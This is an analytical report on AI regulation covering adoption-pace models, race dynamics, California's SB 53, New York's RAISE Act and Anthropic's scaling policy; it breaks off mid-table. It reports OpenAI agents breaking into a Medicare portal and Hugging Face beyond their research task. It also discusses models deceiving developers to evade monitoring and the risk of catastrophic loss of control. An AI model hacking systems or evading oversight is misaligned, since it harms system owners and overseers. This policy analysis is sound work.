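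Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state this result for cases where the damage is large.

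Without regulation, private firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, and so be among the first to use it. One of the economists' remedies is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and high-damage sectors wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this policy always improves on no regulation, provided that firms in every sector bear less than the full damage and the sectors are otherwise alike.

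The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. General-purpose AI has already spread widely, so a slow start is no longer possible for many uses. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out methods for preventing misuse. They acknowledge that such methods could make faster adoption the best choice, in which case successful safety work would shorten the wait.

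### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives over time, however few people use the technology. Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which regulators discover harm only if people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 3 in each period. The expected damage in the first period is 1.2, so using AI then loses 0.2 on average. A planner who ignored the value of learning would therefore reject it.

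But using AI everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it. If it is safe, which has a 60% probability, society gains 1 in the second period. If later gains are valued at 90% of immediate ones, that chance is worth 0.54. Subtracting the expected first-period loss of 0.2 leaves a gain of 0.34, so even a fairly pessimistic planner should try the technology.

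This works because the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. If people could not reverse adoption, the first trial would commit them to continuing harm. Gans finds that the best policy depends on both the source of the evidence and whether adoption is reversible:

| How regulators learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By observing AI in use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may adopt faster |
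| By testing in a laboratory | Learning doesn't change the pace | Optimists should slow down; learning doesn't change the pace for pessimists |

Here an optimist is a planner who would adopt AI even without a chance to learn more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

A monitored early release of a shop's customer-service chatbot may be better than a long wait, because the shop can switch it off and many of its faults will appear only when customers use it. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it calls for more caution, especially if laboratory tests could reveal the danger first.

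Gans warns that laboratory tests are poor at predicting how people will change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broader effects once many people use it. However, he focuses on harms that society can survive and study, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by doing is a bad way to discover a catastrophic risk, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

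Gans also finds that reducing harm and learning by doing are partly substitutes. If a government has invested in cybersecurity or social support, a harmful technology does less damage, so discovering the harm early is less valuable. This result from a formal model gives some support to Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience, although Gans did not design the model to test their proposals.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

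Regulators rarely know how a company learns about its technology, so *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. In the paper's model, a firm decides in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can't go back to a lower level. The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, but it may gain more than society from success or bear less of the harm from failure.

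The regulator can use taxes, fixed caps or other rules. It wants the rule that leaves society best off in the worst case, across everything the firm might know or prefer. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and it changes the cap as evidence arrives.

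The proof starts with the case where the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the regulator's own choice of pace, so that is the most any rule can guarantee. The speed limit guarantees at least as much. If the firm goes more slowly than the limit allows, it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Because the firm is more eager to expand than society is, society also benefits when the firm holds back.

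Another advantage of a speed limit is that the regulator won't later want to replace it with another rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, with a limited number of technology levels, no other rule combines this property with the same guarantee. Their result also holds when a dangerous technology can become safe over time, because researchers find a remedy or governments build suitable institutions. A slower pace then gives researchers and governments more time to act, which is the main argument for developing remedies and institutions together.

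The regulator would need a better measure of AI technology than training compute. It would also have to update the cap as quickly as the evidence changes, because a cap that takes years to revise would lose much of its advantage.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Governments may want to promise both safety and speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) tests whether a regulator can keep two such promises at once. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The other is a deadline for the developer to reach each stage of development, so that a rival does not overtake it.

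Gan models one AI company, which divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months.

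The unknown is the productivity of safety research, or how much risk a month of research removes. Gan's calculation finds the lowest productivity at which the two promises could be compatible:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a monthly hazard of 2.82. At that rate a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492, so safety research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57.
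2. Halving the hazard 5.8 times reduces it by a factor of 57.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, one halving takes about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes.
4. All the halvings together therefore take at least 17.2 months.
5. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 months of permitted delay.
6. Research that is half as productive takes twice as long, or 34.4 months, which is too slow. To finish in 30 months, productivity must be at least 17.2 divided by 30, or 0.57 of the assumed value.

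If the regulator can't rule out productivity below 0.57, it can't promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. It has to relax one of them or find better safety methods. Reordering the research doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible learning throughout.

Passing this test is not enough, because a company that spends everything on safety research never develops the final model. Gan therefore constructs a plan that includes both safety research and development. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research.

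This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can neither offer a plan that does so nor prove that none exists.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.00 | 75% | None |
| One year of safety research, then development | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
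| The same plan | 1.00 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest plan of this type that keeps both promises | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% understates the early disruption. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, then recover most of the value once the company offers the finished model. The plan that loses the least value starts with 7.5 months of safety research and keeps some services running, but customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

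#### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured the main inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of permitted delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios. In that example, outside safety assessment and government risk limits cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treated these measures as a 12-month pause and got the "assumed value" in the calculation by working out how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same reduction.

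Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator that kept the same ceiling would find it easier to meet.

The calculation is most useful for showing what a regulator would need to know. If researchers could demonstrate a minimum productivity for safety research, the regulator could make firmer promises at a lower cost to customers. Researchers therefore need to measure how much risk safety research removes before a regulator can guarantee a risk ceiling with a deadline.

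#### Why delay alone may not help

A rule that slows development can increase risk if safety research doesn't work. Gan considers a rule that reserves computing power for customers and safety, leaving 7.7% for research on more capable models. If the safety research produces nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. This supports putting technical solutions first, at least over rules that only delay development.

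In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause devoted largely to safety research is at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If later models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Whether to do safety research now or later therefore depends partly on how well current methods will work on future models.

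### Weak enforcement and missing information

All four models give the regulator more power or knowledge than real regulators have. Acemoglu and Lensman's most effective tax requires an estimate of the potential damage in every sector. Gans's planner chooses the rate of adoption directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that no firm ever exceeds a speed limit. Li Gan assumes that the company follows the rule and that assessors can measure the monthly risk of catastrophe.

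The last assumption is especially demanding, since no accepted test measures that risk. Replacing the ceiling with fixed shares of computing power avoids the need to measure it. But even if an inspector can see how much computing power a company uses for research, they may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company could appear to comply by relabeling some of its ordinary research as safety research.

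If safety research is less productive than the regulator expected, a risk ceiling delays development, while fixed shares of computing power keep development on schedule but at a higher risk. In Li Gan's scenario, one way of enforcing the ceiling delays development by 25 months if productivity is half the assumed value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter. A government worried about foreign competition might abandon the ceiling during such a delay, even if inspectors could enforce it.

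### What changes when companies race

None of the four models includes a competitor that reacts to what the company does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the same 18-month scenario. Three companies each choose how much computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at one company destroys the future value of all three, but finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

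Each company gets the full benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the added risk. It will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces total hazard by at least 0.083. A common rule chosen to maximise the three companies' combined value would require a reduction of only 0.0025, about a thirty-third as much. Most of the difference arises because one company can improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up, but if all three speed up equally, their chances stay the same.

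| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Finishing early brings no advantage in winning the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan set the influence of the prize to make the companies in the model choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, so the resulting speeds don't predict how fast real companies will race. The comparisons between the rows are more informative than the speeds, although they also depend on the assumptions.

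Under the common rule in the last row, safety research keeps its usual 5% of computing power and the risk is 47%. The plan that starts with a year of safety research also takes 30 months, but its risk is only 2% at the same research productivity. The risk is lower because the plan moves computing power into safety research, much of it before development resumes.

More safety research reduces risk less without a speed limit than with one. If a rule makes every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, the companies respond by racing faster, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If the companies also share a speed limit, the risk falls to 4.1%.

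Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but they don't slow the race. A company that slows down voluntarily also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

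Competition does not always lead to a race. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can observe and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a steady rate. If either company's capabilities go above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster.

When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, mutual restraint is a stable outcome and mutual racing no longer is. Faster progress in safety also makes restraint easier to sustain, so technical work can help governance even before researchers have a complete solution. But the companies may race even if safety advances almost as quickly as they can develop AI.

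Companies are more tempted to break an agreement on restraint if they can develop a stronger model in secret, because they can gain a larger lead before a rival reacts. A duty to disclose internal capabilities could reduce this temptation. Lawmakers could start by requiring companies to disclose the test results they already have, without waiting for a method that makes the models safe.

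## Starting with rules that need no technical solution

A duty to disclose test results governs how a developer works, not what it may build, and regulators can enforce it before anyone has solved alignment. California and New York have passed laws that consist almost entirely of such duties. But these laws have gaps. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and neither law would have required the company to report it. That gap comes from a narrow legal definition, which lawmakers could widen without any new science.

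### Process rules and substantive rules

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines substantive rules as those that limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules as those that limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

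They argue that uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful is a reason to postpone a ban, though not always a sufficient one. It is not a reason to postpone a label, which costs little and may help researchers find out whether the ingredient is harmful.

The argument works only if evidence won't build up by itself while lawmakers wait. Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think it won't, one of which is that developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause.

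Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but the subtler biases that remain are much harder to find. Rare disasters give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions, which had led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The distinction also affects how precise a rule has to be. Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, so a ban above a compute threshold could block harmless models. If a registration duty uses the same threshold, a mistake like that only creates some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues therefore defend compute thresholds for process rules, at least until governments can evaluate models well. A threshold can still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, however light the paperwork is.

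Some rules fall between the two categories. A law might require a company to follow its own published safety plan. If that plan rules out releasing a model that fails a certain test, the process rule has produced a substantive limit that the company chose and the state enforces.

### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for lawmakers. None of them assumes that a particular risk is real.

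| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institution | A government institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and collects good practice |
| Documents about the system | Registration; intended uses and basic facts; computing power used; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Documents about its risks | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release |
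| Scrutiny of the documents | Redacted versions for the public and full versions for authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' |
| Ways to bring problems to light | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reporting |

Most of these rules require documentation. An independent risk assessment will be only as informative as the available tests, but Casper and colleagues propose that the assessor's report state its methods and what access the assessor had, which would at least help readers judge how much weight to give the findings.

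### How much evidence a rule needs

The paper replied to people who wanted "evidence-based AI policy". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill, in September 2024, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new kinds of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

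Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). Casper and colleagues quote them as wanting a high standard of evidence for risks that justify "highly committal policy". They set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions.

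Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use, because nobody could say when they had been met. For example, a public database of AI risks already existed and arguably met the first milestone. They also point out that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. A doctor told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action.

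They add that five of the 17 co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but some people who make that demand are right that the evidence is poor.

The two sides moved closer in June 2025. After his veto, Newsom had asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, and Bommasani became one of the two lead writers of their report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts much more than observed harm as evidence, including modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison, because the science of AI evaluation is still immature.

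Their historical example of path dependence is the early internet, where early choices about design and governance shaped what was possible for decades. They conclude from the history of consumer products and energy that governments should draw on companies' expertise but also have a way to check the companies' safety claims independently, an approach they call "trust but verify".

Cases like these can show that a kind of mistake is possible, but not how likely it is with AI. The internet case also supports both sides, because a bad early rule can last as long as a bad early design. A reporting duty is a fairly safe choice either way, since a legislature can repeal it without anyone having to rebuild a product.

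By this point the disagreement had become quite narrow. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", including whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and reports of harmful events. The 2024 article had also called for a registry and incident reporting, without specifying what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence would justify a ban or a licensing system, and lawmakers can require disclosure without settling it.

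### What governments had adopted

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 objectives. Adding up their ratings gives this snapshot:

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
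| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only measure in place in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States was a government AI institute. The EU's lead came mostly from its AI Act, whose deadlines create problems. The ratings are based on what laws and proposals contained, so they don't measure whether companies complied.

American states have since filled part of the gap. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. On a rough reading, SB 53 meets five of the 15 objectives: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It partly covers basic facts about models, independent assessment and public access to documents. New York's law is similar but adds a form of registration and has no whistleblower section. Neither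 law would change the ratings in the table's American row, which cover only federal measures.

### How the California and New York laws work

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

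When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. The table uses the rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
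|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Scope | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that one occurred |
| Deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
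| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and pay the cost of oversight |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

#### What companies publish

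Under both laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, the company must publish the new version and explain the change.

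Developers also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years.

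Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Because some models never reach the public, large developers also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

#### What counts as an incident

The laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

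- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" means a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes much behaviour that would worry an engineer, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's server without doing lasting damage.

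#### What protects whistleblowers

California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if they turn out to be wrong about the danger.

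If the employee sues over retaliation, they must first show that the report contributed to their treatment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern. An engineer outside the safety teams is covered instead by California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

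### The first evidence on compliance

AI developers disclosed little when the disclosure rules began. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry in 2025. Casper and colleagues made a similar point about selective disclosure, citing the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models.

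The clearest public test of SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI, which had committed to publishing risk assessments, including ones on loss of control. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of releasing new models without publishing the assessments. The accusation has no direct legal effect, because only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, but it illustrates how the law is meant to work. Once a large developer's framework promises an assessment, the company has to carry it out and summarise the results when it releases the model, and anyone can look for the summary.

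Outsiders can easily notice a missing document, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a published summary leaves out a bad result. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but these first official statistics will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will not be able to use them to check for such omissions either.

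SB 53's scope has been a bigger problem than its paperwork. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the attack, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

California pursued the company anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can produce the same information as a reporting duty, but only after officials know about an incident.

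### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is useful because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents, with times given in Australian time.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, as instructed. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information.

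OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

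54 days passed before the breach appears in OpenAI's records, and another 29 before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. By late September, OpenAI had named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

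Applying the American duties to these facts gives a fairly bleak result. The dates assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Duty | Would it have applied? | Deadline if it had | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | No. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no public account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
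| New York incident report | No. The definition is the same, and the law was not yet in force | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 24-hour warning | No. The breach posed no imminent risk to life | 13 August | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| California summary of internal risks | Only if OpenAI treated the breach as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk | The next quarterly summary | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
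| California transparency report | No. It is due when a developer releases a model, and this agent was internal | None | The public |

Even under a wider definition, the report would have gone to the wrong place. SB 53 lets California officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities", which may include foreign governments, but it has no duty to do so. California's whistleblower section has the same gap, because it doesn't mention the Australian government as an authority an employee could write to.

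A better rule would tie reporting to the event instead of the death toll. It could require a developer to notify both a regulator and the system's owner whenever its agent enters someone else's computer system without permission. A short first notice could be due within days, with a full account later. Both state laws already let developers amend a report, so an unfinished investigation would not excuse a late one.

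Deadlines of this kind would not have shortened the first 54 days, because both laws start the clock when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI learned of this one only because it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to keep and review logs of what agents do. That takes some engineering, but searching records for intrusions is much easier than preventing them.

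The recipients need to prepare too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach the people responsible for national cyber security. A government could fix this by giving developers one contact point that staff monitor around the clock. The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for introducing dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, which could establish such a contact point.

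### Burden

Developers may object that even simple paperwork takes staff and money. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed publicly to the most demanding of the 15 practices, such as risk assessments, but they do not estimate the cost. The commitments show that the largest companies can manage these practices. They are weaker evidence that a new developer that has just crossed the threshold could do the same.

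The state laws limit this problem by reserving most duties for large developers. A smaller frontier developer in California still has to report incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large ones. For the smallest of the large developers, the maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a fine is unlikely to ruin any of them, but it may also be too small to change a decision worth billions.

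Differences between states add some work. A company that operates in both New York and California has to plan around New York's 72-hour deadline, even though California allows 15 days. The 2026 rewrite reduced these differences.

### A slope to stricter rules

Another worry is that disclosures will be used to support lawsuits and bans. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that if process rules lead to substantive ones, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. They add that people in a democracy should not be shielded from information about the products they use.

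The record so far is mixed. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and the final law cut both by 90%. After Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in California, the legislature passed a narrower one. But in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach, which Australia did not hear about until September.

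Some supporters also plan for stricter rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and build the evidence that future regulation will need. Companies are therefore right to expect that disclosure may lead to stricter rules. The reply from Casper and colleagues is persuasive if lawmakers weigh the evidence carefully, but less so if they write a law in the weeks after a frightening incident.

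### Disclosure that nobody checks

A company can publish a long framework without anyone with authority ever checking whether the company follows it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. The state also exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot check those either.

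Much now depends on how officials apply the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation and will have a dedicated budget from developers' fees. Independent checks take longer to arrange than a publication duty because they need assessors and access. Publication can start first, and assessors can later check what was published.

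### The incentive not to write dangers down

Written records can hurt a company in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers about emailing a supervisor when they notice a possible fault, because an opposing lawyer may find the email. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 American case, as an example of a company losing partly because it had discussed a risk internally. Without a legal duty to document dangers, a company that carefully records them creates evidence against itself that a careless company avoids.

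A duty to keep records removes part of that advantage, because every company then has a file that a court can demand. Casper and colleagues expect companies to manage risks better when they know outsiders may read how they did it.

SB 53 only partly achieves this. A developer has to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so fewer assessments mean fewer summaries. The state can also punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. New York tries to limit vague promises by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Both states make a developer publicly explain any material change to its framework, so weakening an existing promise at least attracts attention.

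To address this problem, Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. A company that had documented little would then look worse in court than competitors that had written down their risks. None of the seven jurisdictions had adopted the idea by February 2025, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes it.

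## Writing commitments that take effect at a threshold

California and New York require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The strongest promises in those frameworks are if-then commitments, which take effect when a model reaches a stated capability or risk level. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until filters reliably block such requests.

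A company can make an if-then commitment before the filter it promises exists. A rule tied to a technical milestone can also be written in advance, such as one requiring audits for deception once researchers have a good detector. If the research is late, the milestone rule takes effect later, whereas the if-then commitment requires the company to hold back the model until the filter is ready.

People who disagree about the risk can also agree on the commitment. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a weapon can easily accept the promise, because they expect it never to take effect. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests that concrete thresholds could lead to compromises of this kind on automating AI research.

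### The parts of a commitment

Anthropic published the first company policy built on such commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its early versions show the five parts a drafter has to write.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | Anthropic's early policy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which capability or risk matters | For example, biological knowledge that could help someone make a dangerous weapon |
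| Test | How anyone will know that a model has reached it | Anthropic's own evaluations, at first every three months |
| Safeguard | What must be in place by then | Stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights |
| Default | What happens if the safeguard is missing | Anthropic pauses development and deployment |
| Decision-maker | Who applies the other four parts | Anthropic |

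### What the 2023 design achieved

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic (2026) recounts that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would need. The company hoped the policy would push its staff to finish safeguards in time and lead other companies to adopt similar rules. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments a reason to act.

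The pressure on staff seems to have worked. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. It put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

But the company that had to meet the standards could also rewrite them. In the same month, May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, according to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). It had earlier finished a round of evaluations three days late, and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. Each change may have been sensible, but no outsider had to approve it.

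The thresholds worked less well. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

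Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but that gave it only a weak case for asking competitors and governments to do the same.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund compare the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

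| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
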